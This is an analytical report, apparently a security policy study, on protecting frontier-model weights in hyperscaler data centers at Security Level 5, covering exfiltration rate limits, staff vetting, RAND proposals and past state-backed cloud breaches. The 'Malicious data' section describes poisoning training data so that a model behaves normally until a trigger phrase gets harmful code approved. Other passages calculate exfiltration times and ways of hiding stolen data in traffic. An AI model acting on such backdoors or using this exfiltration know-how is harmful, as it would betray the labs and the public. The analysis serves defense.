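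These rules apply to the host's staff too. A technician without SenL-5 needs a SenL-5 escort for the entire visit, and the lab has to log everything the technician does. If 20 such technicians are at work around the clock, the lab needs about 100 SenL-5 staff just to escort them, at five people per post. Vetting the regular technicians would probably be cheaper, but the host would then have to let the lab investigate its employees and restrict their future jobs.

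For companies further down the chain, the draft relies on contracts. The security terms in a main contractor's contract must also appear in its subcontractors' contracts, and the lab should look into its suppliers' suppliers, down to the fourth or fifth company in the chain. At a site like Abilene, the duties might pass from OpenAI to Oracle, then to Crusoe, and then to an electrical firm.

If Crusoe passes the terms down, the electrical firm can't claim it never agreed to them. But OpenAI normally couldn't enforce a contract between Crusoe and that firm, so it would depend on Crusoe to notice a breach and act on it. A lab can reduce this problem by asking for the right to inspect every company in the chain.

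### The limit on outgoing data

The draft's last line of defense against theft is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. It should work even if an attacker has defeated everything else and nobody has noticed. The time needed to steal a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. For 2 terabytes at 1 megabyte a second, that is

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days

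The table gives the same calculation for other limits. The third column allows for the tenfold reduction in size that RAND (2024) advises defenders to assume. The last column is based on an assumed 4 bytes per token of text.

| Outgoing limit | Time to take 2 terabytes | Time if the thief needs only 200 gigabytes | Tokens the site can send per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 megabytes a second | 14 hours | 1.4 hours | 10 million |
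| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 2.3 days | 250,000 |
| 100 kilobytes a second | 231 days | 23 days | 25,000 |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (RAND's example) | 571 years | 57 years | 28 |

A limit of 1 megabyte a second isn't enough by itself against an attacker who is willing to work for years. For 200 gigabytes to take three years to leave the cluster, the lab would have to set the limit at about 2 kilobytes a second. That is roughly 500 tokens a second, enough to serve ten people at 50 tokens a second each.

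A lab can accept a higher limit if it expects to notice the theft in time. An attacker who needs 23 days has to stay hidden for all of them, and the lab may have replaced the model by the time a slower theft is complete. The draft therefore calls for the lab to record how much data crosses the boundary and to look for unusual patterns and hidden messages. It doesn't specify a number for the limit, which would depend on the model's size and the attackers the lab expects.

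The limit also has to apply to all copies of the model combined. If four enclaves hold the same weights and each is allowed to send 1 megabyte a second, an attacker inside all four could take a quarter of the model from each and finish in about 6 days instead of 23.

Small secrets can get through any practical limit on outgoing data. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief can send out a 32-byte encryption key almost instantly, and one who already has an encrypted copy of the weights needs nothing else. A 10-megabyte collection of research code takes under two minutes. RAND listed 44 ways to steal a lab's research ideas, compared with 38 for its weights, and the limit does little to stop most thefts of research ideas.

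### The conflict with serving many users

A popular AI service has to send out a lot of text. Suppose one site produces 10 million tokens a second, enough to serve 200,000 people at 50 tokens a second each. At 4 bytes per token, its answers take up 40 megabytes a second. An attacker who took over that whole connection could copy out 2 terabytes of weights in about 14 hours.

Users would notice if their answers stopped, so a careful thief would use only part of the connection. If the thief hid stolen data in 1 percent of the traffic, the theft would take about 58 days, or 6 days for a model compressed to 200 gigabytes. The lab would have to find that 1 percent among millions of genuine answers.

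The draft suggests some ways to send less data. Many models write long private reasoning before they answer, and the lab can delete this inside the enclave. If nine of every ten tokens are reasoning, the site's outflow falls from 40 to 4 megabytes a second, and the theft takes almost 6 days instead of 14 hours. The lab could also send each token as its number in the model's vocabulary instead of spelling it out, which would cut the remaining outflow roughly in half. But even with both measures, a busy site would need a limit many times higher than the ones that give good protection.

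Thiergart and colleagues avoid the conflict by keeping the public out. Outsiders can't reach any part of the SL5 Network, so a lab can't use it to serve customers. The lab's own researchers can still use a covered model, and the traffic they create is less worrying. If 2,000 employees each received 50 tokens a second at once, the enclave would send out 400 kilobytes a second, but only to the rest of the isolated network. A thief would still have to get the weights out of that network.

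A lab that followed the draft would need at least isolated clusters for covered models and connected clusters for the models it sells. This works as long as the best model stays in the lab. But if the lab sells a covered model, it has to copy the weights to connected machines, and an attacker can target those copies instead of the enclave.

Each lab decides which models to cover. A lab under pressure to earn money from an expensive new model therefore has a reason to conclude that the model doesn't need SL5. The draft's argument is strongest if internal research becomes more valuable than sales. Until then, isolation could cost a lab much of its income.

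### RAND's two versions of SL5

RAND faced the same conflict in 2024. Its SL5 benchmark called for a completely isolated network but made an exception for weights in "production use", meaning those of models serving customers. RAND wrote that more research was needed before a lab could serve customers while meeting SL5. Its experts also argued heatedly about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought they would fail and badly disrupt legitimate work.

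RAND's later study, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes a type of site that would meet SL5 but only run finished models. The table compares the three proposals.

| | RAND's 2024 benchmark | SL5 Task Force draft | RAND's 2026 inference site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Protecting weights wherever a lab keeps them | Training, research and internal use | Running finished models |
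| Outside connections | None, except for production use | None | Limited, through one-way links |
| Software | Written by the lab or an extremely reliable supplier | Tested and signed code only, inside enclaves | Fixed |
| Access to the site | Supervision for everyone | SenL-5 staff in pairs, escorts for others | Restricted |
| When a lab could have it | Not yet possible in 2024 | 2028 or 2029 | Now, with proven technologies |

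RAND's 2024 list includes several measures that are not in the draft. It calls for eight independent layers of security, twice as many as for SL4. Each answer should take the same time to produce, so that an attacker can't learn anything from the delay. Lost keys should be unrecoverable, because a recovery system gives thieves another way in. The list also calls for bodyguard-style protection of executives and of people who handle sensitive material. The draft covers only slow projects, so these measures may still be added.

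The 2026 inference site depends on data diodes, devices that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. A simple version has a light source at one end of an optical fiber and only a detector at the other. An intruder can't send commands back through an outgoing diode because the receiving end has no equipment to transmit them.

An inference site has to receive questions and send answers, so it needs at least one link in each direction. RAND's design divides the site into strictly separated parts and uses mathematical proof to check the rules for exchanging data between them. A data diode on the outgoing link doesn't limit how much data leaves, so the site would still need a limit on the outgoing data rate or some other check on its answers.

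RAND accepts that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the site unsuitable for most customers. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and trial projects. Comer and Young (2026) take a similar approach in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, slides for a talk they gave a little over four months before the study came out. Comer is also at RAND. They started from the losses the owner most wants to prevent and removed every step and feature the site could do without. The result is a custom-built facility with no networking and very few people on site. It is available only some of the time, and its users must be able to wait for answers.

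Comer and Young also concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data center has "limited upside". If they are right, the most secure cluster would look very little like the sites hyperscalers build today.

RAND thinks a lab could build such a site now, though in 2024 it considered SL5 impossible. Its view probably changed mainly because the new design does much less. The site doesn't have to train models, accept frequent software changes or serve millions of people. RAND still recommends that interested parties begin detailed design and prototyping, so its confidence is based on the individual technologies rather than a working site.

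The diodes and proofs at an inference site don't help if an attacker copies the weights where the lab trains the model. A lab would therefore need something like the Task Force's enclaves for training, and could use RAND's design to serve a small number of customers who need SL5. Neither proposal offers SL5 for a mass-market service. Labs are also far from SL5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that puts both companies at or just below SL3.

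### Can private companies vet people well enough?

Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5. From the sources it can legally consult, a lab can find a criminal conviction or a false entry on a résumé, but it normally can't ask an intelligence agency whether an applicant has met a foreign spy. Privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may also restrict how closely a lab can monitor its employees. The draft has no settled method for screening people who aren't US citizens, and frontier labs employ many of them.

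The draft lists three ways for the government to help: classified contracts, which could give lab staff access to official clearances; sharing information about threats; and new laws. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government should treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility instead of leaving it to the companies.

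Government vetting would help but wouldn't solve the problem. RAND's examples of serious breaches include some at several US intelligence agencies, whose staff all had clearances. The host's technicians would also need clearances, or the attacker could recruit one of them.

The draft lets the lab's chief security officer or site manager certify a Red Zone, whereas a government agency approves rooms for secret intelligence. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether self-certification provides much assurance. An officer whose employer is waiting to start a billion-dollar cluster would be under heavy pressure to sign.

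### Training across several sites

The rule against connecting enclaves would make it very hard to train one model at several distant sites. With data parallelism, the sites must regularly exchange updates to the model. An exchange of 2 terabytes takes 23 days at 1 megabyte a second. A courier could deliver the same data on encrypted disks within a day, equivalent to about 23 megabytes a second, but current training methods exchange data far more often than once a day.

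The draft offers one speculative solution for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Each site could work independently for a day, and couriers could then carry the adjustments between sites. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether this would work well enough.

They also ask whether the ban is necessary, since labs might be able to connect their enclaves if several encryption devices in a row could protect a long-distance link against a capable state. Encryption would protect the data on the cable, but an intruder at one site could still use the link to take weights quickly from another.

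If the ban stays, a lab would have to fit each large training run into one facility. That could mean a whole campus or only one hall, because the draft is unclear on whether a campus with several buildings counts as one facility. Its rules for armored cables between buildings suggest that it might.

### Malicious data

An isolated network still needs data from outside, including software, training text and other researchers' results. An attacker can use this data to get in without a network connection. For example, a spy agency could publish web pages that teach a model to behave normally until it sees a certain phrase. If the lab later uses that model to review code, an attacker might get a harmful change approved by including the phrase in the code. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could tamper with both the lab's software and its training data, so that each attack makes the other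 more effective.

The draft requires the lab to hold all incoming data in a separate staging area until automatic tools have screened it. The tools quarantine anything suspicious, and people then review either all of it or a sample. But Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available tools can't reliably catch a sophisticated attacker, and that nobody knows whether research will produce better ones.

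Human reviewers can't make up for weak tools at this scale. Suppose a lab collects 10 trillion tokens of training text and its tools flag 0.1 percent, or 10 billion tokens. A person reading 250 words (about 333 tokens) a minute would need 500,000 hours to read all the flagged text, which is a year's work for about 250 people. The reviewers would see only what the tools had flagged, and a skilled attacker would try to write text that the tools miss.

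## What state-backed attackers have done to cloud providers

In the publicly known cases, state-backed attackers have harmed cloud companies by simple means, including an outdated key, a guessed password and drones. These are simpler than the secret methods that the draft SL5 standard is meant to defend against. No source establishes that any of these attackers stole a frontier model's weights.

| Case | Layer that failed | Kind of weakness | Exposure of a dedicated cluster |
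|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft signing key, 2023 | Identity system | Technical flaw and poor key management | Emails about the cluster; the servers only if they accepted the forged logins |
| Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–24 | Old test account | Organizational | Indirect, through passwords and plans in email |
| China-based engineers on US defense systems, reported in 2025 | Host's maintenance staff | Organizational; no known theft | Direct, if such staff maintain the cluster and no technical barrier stops them |
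| North Korean worker at Amazon, reported in 2025 | Contractor's hiring | Organizational | Depends on what the worker could reach |
| ConnectWise, 2026 | Supplier's logins | Mainly organizational | Only if the lab or host gave the supplier access |
| Iranian strikes on Amazon, 2026 | Buildings and power | Physical | Outage and loss of data, not theft |

### The stolen signing key

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, reconstructs the attack.

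When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token, a small piece of data that tells other services who the user is. Microsoft signs each token with a secret key, so anyone who has the key can forge tokens. The attack went like this:

1. The group obtained a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts.
2. It used the key to sign tokens in its victims' names.
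3. Microsoft's email service for businesses and governments should have rejected a consumer key, but a software flaw made it accept the tokens.
4. The group opened the mailboxes through the ordinary web page, without anyone's password.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It was still replacing consumer keys by hand, and stopped that year after a major outage linked to the process. It had no automatic system to warn staff that an old key was still active.

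The Board concluded that the attack was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate". Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked. The group could exploit the flaw in the email service only because Microsoft had left a seven-year-old key in use.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, through an alert the department had written for unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used a log that Microsoft provided only to customers with a premium license. By the time of the discovery, the group had been inside some mailboxes for weeks, and its access to some lasted at least six weeks. A thief could steal a large model in that time even if outgoing transfers were limited to 1 megabyte a second. A lab's contract should therefore specify which of the host's logs the lab will receive.

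Microsoft investigated 46 theories about how the group got the key. In September 2023 it published the one it considered most probable, that the key had leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realized it had no evidence of such a file, but it didn't correct this explanation publicly until March 2024. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the theft had happened. A lab that trusted a similar explanation from its host might spend months fixing the wrong weakness.

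The group was after email, so a lab that used the service could have lost messages about its cluster but not the weights in the cluster's memory. A stolen signing key for the system that identifies a cluster's administrators would be much more dangerous, and exclusive use of the hardware wouldn't protect the lab. Hardware security keys wouldn't either, because a forged token skips the login step that checks them. Even requiring two people to approve access could fail, since the attacker could forge tokens for both. A lab can reduce this danger by checking who is asking for the weights with its own system and signing keys.

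Microsoft invalidated the stolen key on June 24, 2023, eight days after the State Department's warning. In September 2024 it reported that it had moved its token-signing keys into dedicated security hardware and automated their replacement. The hardware makes a key harder to copy, and regular replacement limits how long a stolen one works. The Board's findings are therefore out of date on how Microsoft handles these keys.

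### How the group prepared

Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network before. Microsoft believes that the group first compromised the computer of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, which Microsoft bought in 2020. After the purchase, Microsoft gave the engineer a corporate login without noticing that the computer was compromised. In 2021 the group captured a token from the computer and used the token to pose as the engineer.

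Once inside, the group looked for documents about identity systems and Azure management. Microsoft thinks this intrusion probably led to the 2023 attack, but it had no specific evidence linking the two. A host takes the same risk if it buys another company or lets a contractor's laptop onto its network while building a cluster.

Google has linked at least one entity tied to Storm-0558 to the group behind Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, that group wanted to know where companies kept the source code for their login systems, how they stored the keys and which engineers worked on the code. These attackers seem to have long understood that breaking into a provider's identity system can be more useful than breaking into one customer.

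### Microsoft's corporate email

In November 2023, Russian hackers got into an old Microsoft test account by password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* (2024) reports that they then accessed the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them on January 12, 2024.

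In March, after detecting the intrusion, Microsoft was still trying to evict the hackers, who worked for Russia's SVR foreign intelligence service (Fortune, 2024). They had used information from the emails to reach source code and internal systems, and were also trying to break into customers' networks. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the "customer-facing systems" it hosts had been compromised (The Stack, 2024).

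On that evidence, the attack wouldn't have given the SVR direct access to a dedicated cluster. But a host's security staff may discuss unfixed flaws, network plans and repairs by email, and some people still send passwords that way. A spy could also study the host's source code for weaknesses to exploit later. The cause was mainly organizational, since Microsoft had forgotten about an account that had a guessable password and could be used to reach corporate email.

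### Engineers in China on US defense systems

The news organization ProPublica revealed in 2025 that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the US Defense Department's cloud systems. To satisfy the department's citizenship restrictions on sensitive work, Microsoft had US citizens with security clearances, called digital escorts, supervise the engineers. Many escorts lacked the technical skill to judge the engineers' work. ProPublica described the arrangement as a serious opportunity for spying and sabotage but did not report a proven case of either.

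Pentagon officials under three presidents did not notice the practice. Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement to the government, but a copy of its security plan obtained by ProPublica did not mention its operations in China or foreign engineers. A lab that relies on its host's security documents could also miss an arrangement like this for years.

Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work after the first reports. According to ProPublica, it also confirmed a similar escort arrangement in its cloud for other government customers and declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over the defense work. In September 2025 the department banned its suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems. ProPublica reports that suppliers must also keep a digital record of maintenance by foreign engineers. A lab could write both rules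 into its own contracts.

Reserving the machines for one customer doesn't reduce this danger, because someone still has to maintain them. The draft SL5 standard also relies on escorts. It requires them to have the highest clearance, but a clearance doesn't prove that they would recognize a malicious command. A lab could use its own engineers as escorts for sensitive repairs. With a design such as Amazon's Nitro, less depends on the escort's skill.

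### Attacks through suppliers, contractors and customers

In October 2026 an attacker reached many customers of Microsoft's cloud by using the access of a supplier, ConnectWise, which sells software to companies that manage other businesses' computers. *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service as hacker targets Microsoft 365 users* (Jones, 2026) reports that the attacker used compromised logins. Microsoft attributed the attack to a group aligned with the Chinese state, according to *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026).

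The group automated the attack with a security-testing tool that uses AI agents. The attack made 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute and reached accounts at more than 2,250 organizations. An attack that fast could try every administrator's account on a cluster before anyone read the first alert. This one would endanger a dedicated cluster only if the lab or its host had given the supplier a login, so a lab should find out which outside companies have one.

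A North Korean IT worker entered Amazon's environment through an outside contractor. Amazon caught the worker by noticing subtle oddities in behavior, not by detecting malware. Someone hired under a false identity has a genuine login, so a host can't rely on access controls alone to keep them out.

AWS's *Amazon Threat Intelligence identifies Russian cyber threat group targeting Western critical infrastructure* (2025) describes a years-long campaign in which Russian state-sponsored hackers increasingly got in through customers' network devices that seemed to be misconfigured. From there, they collected logins and moved into the victims' online services. Amazon has an interest in pointing out its customers' mistakes, but the risk is real for a lab that runs its own firewall on a bare-metal cluster.

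In November 2026 hackers broke into Cloud One, the US Air Force's main cloud platform. Reuters reported that the breach paused migrations and blocked updates (Stanciuc, 2026, *Hackers breached the US Air Force’s Cloud One platform, Reuters reports*). SecurityWeek's *Hackers Got Into the Air Force Cloud Computing System* (2026) adds that the breach didn't affect classified or mission-critical systems and that the White House's security councils were investigating. Until investigators establish who did it and how, it is too early to call this a state-backed attack or to blame a cloud provider.

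### Why the list of cases is incomplete

All these cases became public because someone noticed them. A theft of weights could be as hard to notice as the 2023 email attack, in which Microsoft had to identify most of the 22 victim organizations because they couldn't have found the intrusion themselves. Microsoft estimated the attack's start from logs that it normally kept for only 30 days, so the group may have started earlier.

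Cloud companies also don't have to disclose every security flaw they find. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that they don't always publish flaws they can fix without their customers' help. A lab may therefore never learn that its host had a serious weakness, or how long it lasted.

Microsoft appears in so many of these cases partly because of its own failures and partly because its many government customers make it an attractive target. It also has a large security team looking for intruders, and a government panel examined one of its breaches in unusual detail. A smaller AI cloud might not notice the same attack, so a company's absence from this list doesn't show that its clusters are safer.

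### Drone strikes on Amazon's data centers

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centers in the Persian Gulf region. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone that landed nearby damaged one in Bahrain (Fortune, 2026). The strikes cut power, and the fire suppression systems caused water damage.

Six months later, Amazon announced that it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, each a separate group of data centers. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by using backups or copying data they could still reach.

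Other reported strikes are less certain. In April, the Financial Times cited an unnamed source who said an Iranian attack had damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Iran also claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai denied it (Tom's Hardware, *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*). The city's authorities confirmed only that debris from an intercepted weapon fell on the front of an Oracle building, The Tribune reported. In July, Iran claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain, but neither Amazon nor any US or Bahraini official confirmed it.

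A similar strike could stop a dedicated cluster for months. Amazon's ordinary customers could move to another region, but a lab that lost a gigawatt of accelerators would struggle to find as many elsewhere. Copies of its checkpoints at another site would preserve the training done so far. A strike wouldn't normally help anyone steal the weights.

Iran has already threatened one such cluster. In April its armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE, the 1-gigawatt first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, as a potential target. The video included a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts US troops. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story, notes that the location wasn't public at the time. Keeping a site's address secret is evidently weak protection against a state.

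Reuters' sources expect the UAE to keep the first phase where it is, add protection, and spread the rest across the country. Officials are considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42, the Emirati company that leads the project, said work was progressing as planned. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cautions that such defenses are expensive and may not stop repeated swarms of cheap drones or attacks on the power supply. Spreading the campus out would limit what one attack could destroy, but it would give thieves more sites and links to target.

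A threat alone might also create an opportunity for theft. In April, Iran warned employees of several US technology companies to evacuate their workplaces, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). If guards and technicians leave a cluster running, nobody is there to stop an intruder from opening a server. A lab can shut the machines down before the staff leave, which clears the weights from the accelerators' memory, and withhold the decryption keys until its own people have inspected the site.

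## Whether a cluster built by a hyperscaler can reach Security Level 5

A hyperscaler that fixed every weakness behind those breaches would still be well short of SL5. Amazon, Microsoft or Google would also have to change how it puts up buildings, chooses chips and staffs a site. Some of these changes depend on the lab, outside chip makers or the US government.

### Who has to meet each requirement

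The table sorts the main requirements of the draft SL5 standard by who must act. The third column is partly inference, because Thiergart and colleagues warn against late retrofits in general but don't rate each measure. No lab or host has publicly shown that a dedicated cluster fully meets any of the requirements, so the last column gives the closest public example.

| Requirement | Who has to act | Can it be added after construction? | Closest public example |
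|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no outside connections | Lab and operator | Yes, if the operator moves its management systems and staff on site | Amazon's cloud for Top Secret government work |
| Weight Enclaves that run only signed code | Lab | Mostly, through software and rewiring | Amazon's Nitro servers, though the rule covers only Amazon's own software |
| Hardware limit on outgoing data | Lab and operator | Yes | None known |
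| Shielded building shell without windows | Builder; the lab certifies it | Only with major rebuilding | Government-accredited rooms for secret intelligence |
| Shielded racks | Operator and rack maker | With difficulty, because of the cooling and power connections | None known |
| Accelerators that can refuse their own server | Chip maker | No, the owner has to replace the chips | Nvidia's Vera Rubin, which has some of the features |
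| Vetted staff working in pairs | Lab and operator, probably with government help | Yes, over many months | Cleared staff in Amazon's Top Secret cloud |
| Two makes of encryption device between sites | Lab and operator | Yes | None known |
| Inspected parts from vetted suppliers | Lab, operator and chip maker | Only partly, for parts already installed | Firmware checks on delivery, which are much weaker |
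| Screening of incoming data | Lab | Yes, but no current tool is reliable enough | None known |

A lab and its host can add rules, staff and network equipment to a running site. Building a continuous shielded shell around halls full of working machines would be far harder, and no software update can give a chip control over its own memory if the chip lacks the circuits for it. Existing sites therefore probably can't reach SL5 without new accelerators and substantial rebuilding. Owners replace accelerators every few years anyway, so the building may be the more lasting obstacle.

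Some of the best security tools are available only to the government and its contractors. Thiergart and colleagues give two examples: the strongest network encryption devices that the National Security Agency certifies, and a program of trusted chip factories. They haven't determined whether commercial encryption devices are good enough for SL5. Hyperscalers hold many government contracts, but those contracts don't necessarily let them use these tools for a private lab.

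### Chips, servers and security teams

The first argument that a hyperscaler could reach SL5 is its control over hardware. A lab that wants an accelerator that can reject requests from its own server normally has to persuade a chip maker years in advance. Amazon and Google design their own accelerators, so they could build this feature into their next chip. Ascend-CC (2024) describes a design for such an accelerator, which controls its own memory and checks that tasks run in an approved order, so the lab doesn't have to trust the server's main processor.

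This advantage only partly carries over to a gigawatt training site. A feature that Amazon adds to its next chip design won't be in the roughly half a million Trainium2 chips already at Project Rainier. Thiergart and colleagues aren't sure that suitable accelerators will be available in time. They also warn that an attacker who alters a chip in the factory can bypass all its other protections, and chip designers often pay another company to manufacture their chips. Thiergart said in May 2025 that there was no time to bring the supply chain to the United States, so labs would need other safeguards to compensate.

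A lab could avoid waiting for new chips by combining many small calculation steps into a few large programs. It would check in advance that these programs can't leak data, alone or in combination, and allow the accelerators to run nothing else. This would require no work from the chip maker, but it would complicate the work of the lab's engineers. It is also unclear whether the method would work for training.

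Control over the hardware doesn't simplify the lab's own software either. Researchers who developed RAND's security levels wrote in an essay for IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) that a leading lab can have up to billions of lines of code. A flaw in code that the lab has approved and signed could expose the weights even on the best chip.

Hyperscalers also employ large security teams, an advantage over small cloud companies. A gigawatt site is valuable enough to have its own team. But a large team doesn't guarantee security, as the break-ins at Microsoft showed. Thiergart pointed out that an engineer took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google, which most people regard as a leader in security. IAPS adds that foreign attackers frequently breach even high-security government systems.

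### Classified cloud regions as a precedent

The best evidence for the hyperscalers comes from their work for US intelligence agencies and the military. Amazon says it opened the first air-gapped commercial cloud (one with no connection to the internet) for classified work in 2014. In 2017 it added a region for Secret data, the level below Top Secret. Defense One's *Amazon Offers 2nd Air-Gapped Cloud For Top-Secret Data* (2021) reports that Amazon then opened a second Top Secret region at an undisclosed location more than 1,000 miles from the first, which is in northern Virginia.

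AWS says its Top Secret cloud is completely isolated, both physically and by network, and that US citizens with security clearances support it around the clock. Its Secret cloud is authorized at Impact Level 6, the US military's standard for cloud systems that hold Secret data. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the full SL5 standard on top of Impact Level 6, so AWS already runs data centers that meet the planned baseline for SL5.

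The use of such clouds is spreading:

- In June 2026, NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud environment with Amazon for Secret and Restricted Data, a legal category that covers nuclear weapons design.
- Mitchell (2026), in *AWS launches Secret-West cloud for defence contractors*, reports that private companies can now use a Secret region if their staff and buildings have the necessary government approvals.
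- CoreWeave plans to run its AI cloud inside data centers accredited for secret intelligence, with the defense contractor Leidos, according to Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.
- Oracle is the front-runner to build an air-gapped cloud for Japan, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle leads race to build Japan an air-gapped cloud*, reports.

CoreWeave's plan is especially relevant because the draft SL5 standard adapts its building requirements from the rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. If CoreWeave and Leidos succeed, they will have put modern accelerators in buildings of roughly the type the draft requires.

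These clouds have also hosted frontier models. Fortune (2026) describes a 2024 deal in which Amazon and the software company Palantir provided the secure platforms and cloud services for a lab's AI. A hyperscaler can therefore run a finished model in a restricted government environment.

A gigawatt training site would be much larger than anything this precedent covers. In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new AI and supercomputing capacity for the government, with construction due to begin in 2026. That is more than Abilene's 824 megawatts for computers, but Amazon will spread it across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, and GovCloud handles unclassified work. Amazon hasn't published the split, but equal shares would give each category about 430 megawatts, probably divided among several sites.

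Classified clouds' long record also comes mostly from storing data and running software, which require far fewer experimental changes than a training run. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon planned to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train models on classified data in accredited data centers. Until then, models could process such data but not be trained on it. Training would start from a copy of an existing model, so it would resemble fine-tuning more than training a frontier model from scratch.

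Classified clouds also rely on government vetting, which a lab can't get on demand. Thiergart considered the US clearance process too slow for the AI industry, and many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens. A hyperscaler could probably staff its side of a site with cleared technicians it already employs, if it had enough of them, but the lab's researchers would be harder to clear.

Finally, government accreditation at the Top Secret level certifies that a system follows a set of rules, whereas SL5 is defined by the attackers that a system could plausibly stop. Amazon's Top Secret regions may be extremely secure, but there is no public record of how they have performed against the most capable states, and a government would probably keep a serious breach secret.

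The classified regions show that a hyperscaler can operate without the internet, but not that it could train a frontier model that way.

### Remote management and staff access

The first argument against a hyperscaler's cluster reaching Security Level 5 is that hyperscalers rely on remote management, which an isolated network rules out. IAPS lists management networks among the routes a thief could use to take weights out of a data center, so closing that route would improve security. But the site would then need its own control center and copies of the management software, as well as enough experts nearby to deal with rare faults.

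Amazon's Top Secret cloud is the strongest evidence against this objection, because Amazon already runs large systems behind an air gap. A gigawatt site would also be big enough to justify its own control center. The site would get security fixes later, since staff would have to screen each update before bringing it in. Managing such a site seems possible, though expensive and slow.

A second difficulty is the number of people who need access. The draft requires the most highly vetted staff to work in pairs and to escort everyone else, and a cluster with tens of thousands of servers breaks down constantly. Some invented numbers give an idea of the work involved. Suppose a site has 30,000 servers, each server needs one repair a year, and each repair takes two people two hours:

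30,000 repairs ÷ 365 days = about 82 repairs a day

82 repairs × 2 people × 2 hours = about 330 hours of work a day

That is about 41 eight-hour shifts a day, or roughly 60 full-time employees to cover all seven days. A hyperscaler could vet that many people. If servers failed four times as often, it would need about 230, far fewer than the 7,000 tradespeople who came to Abilene every day. Routine repairs therefore seem manageable, and construction is the harder problem. The host could finish the whole site and inspect it before any weights arrive, but expensive machines might sit idle for months until the last building is finished.

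The lab's own researchers need access too. In 2025 Thiergart said that few leading engineers would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data center. She also thought that the strict separation of information in most secret government programs would slow the labs down too much. The 2026 draft addresses the first problem by allowing shielded offices in cities such as San Francisco, connected to the data center by encrypted lines. Researchers would still have to give up their usual laptops and internet connection while using the protected network.

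### Training across sites

Microsoft built its Fairwater sites so that one training job could run across several of them, but the draft forbids network connections between Weight Enclaves. If the best models need more computing power than any single site has, a lab that follows this rule could fall behind its rivals.

A single campus can produce a frontier model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra at Abilene when no more than six of the campus's eight buildings had been delivered. Future models may need more compute, but hyperscalers are also building larger campuses.

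The reply is weaker if "a single facility" means one building. Thiergart and colleagues haven't decided whether an enclave should be isolated at the level of a rack, a room or a building. Abilene's eight buildings each have about 103 megawatts for computers, so a training run that fills the campus for three months would take about two years in one building, if speed depended only on computing power. A hyperscaler needs to know what counts as a single facility before it plans a site, because it could design one very large hall or connect several buildings inside a single protected perimeter.

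### Building speed and security

Companies were building AI data centers faster than they were securing them, according to a Lava Labs report that SecurityWeek covered in July 2026. Shielded walls take time to build and test, and inspectors can't take apart 1,400 GPUs a day, the rate at which Oracle recently delivered them at Abilene.

By a rough estimate from Amazon's planned spending, a three-month delay for inspections at a 1-gigawatt site would cost nearly $2 billion. Amazon plans to spend $50 billion for 1.3 gigawatts, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. Spread evenly over five years of use, that is about $640 million for each idle month. The real figure could be lower because buildings last longer than five years, or higher because a lab also falls behind its competitors.

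The IFP essay and the IAPS study both predict that companies will underinvest in security, because a company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or sabotages its models but pays the whole cost of preventing it. The IFP essay adds that a lab that spends heavily on security falls behind if other labs don't.

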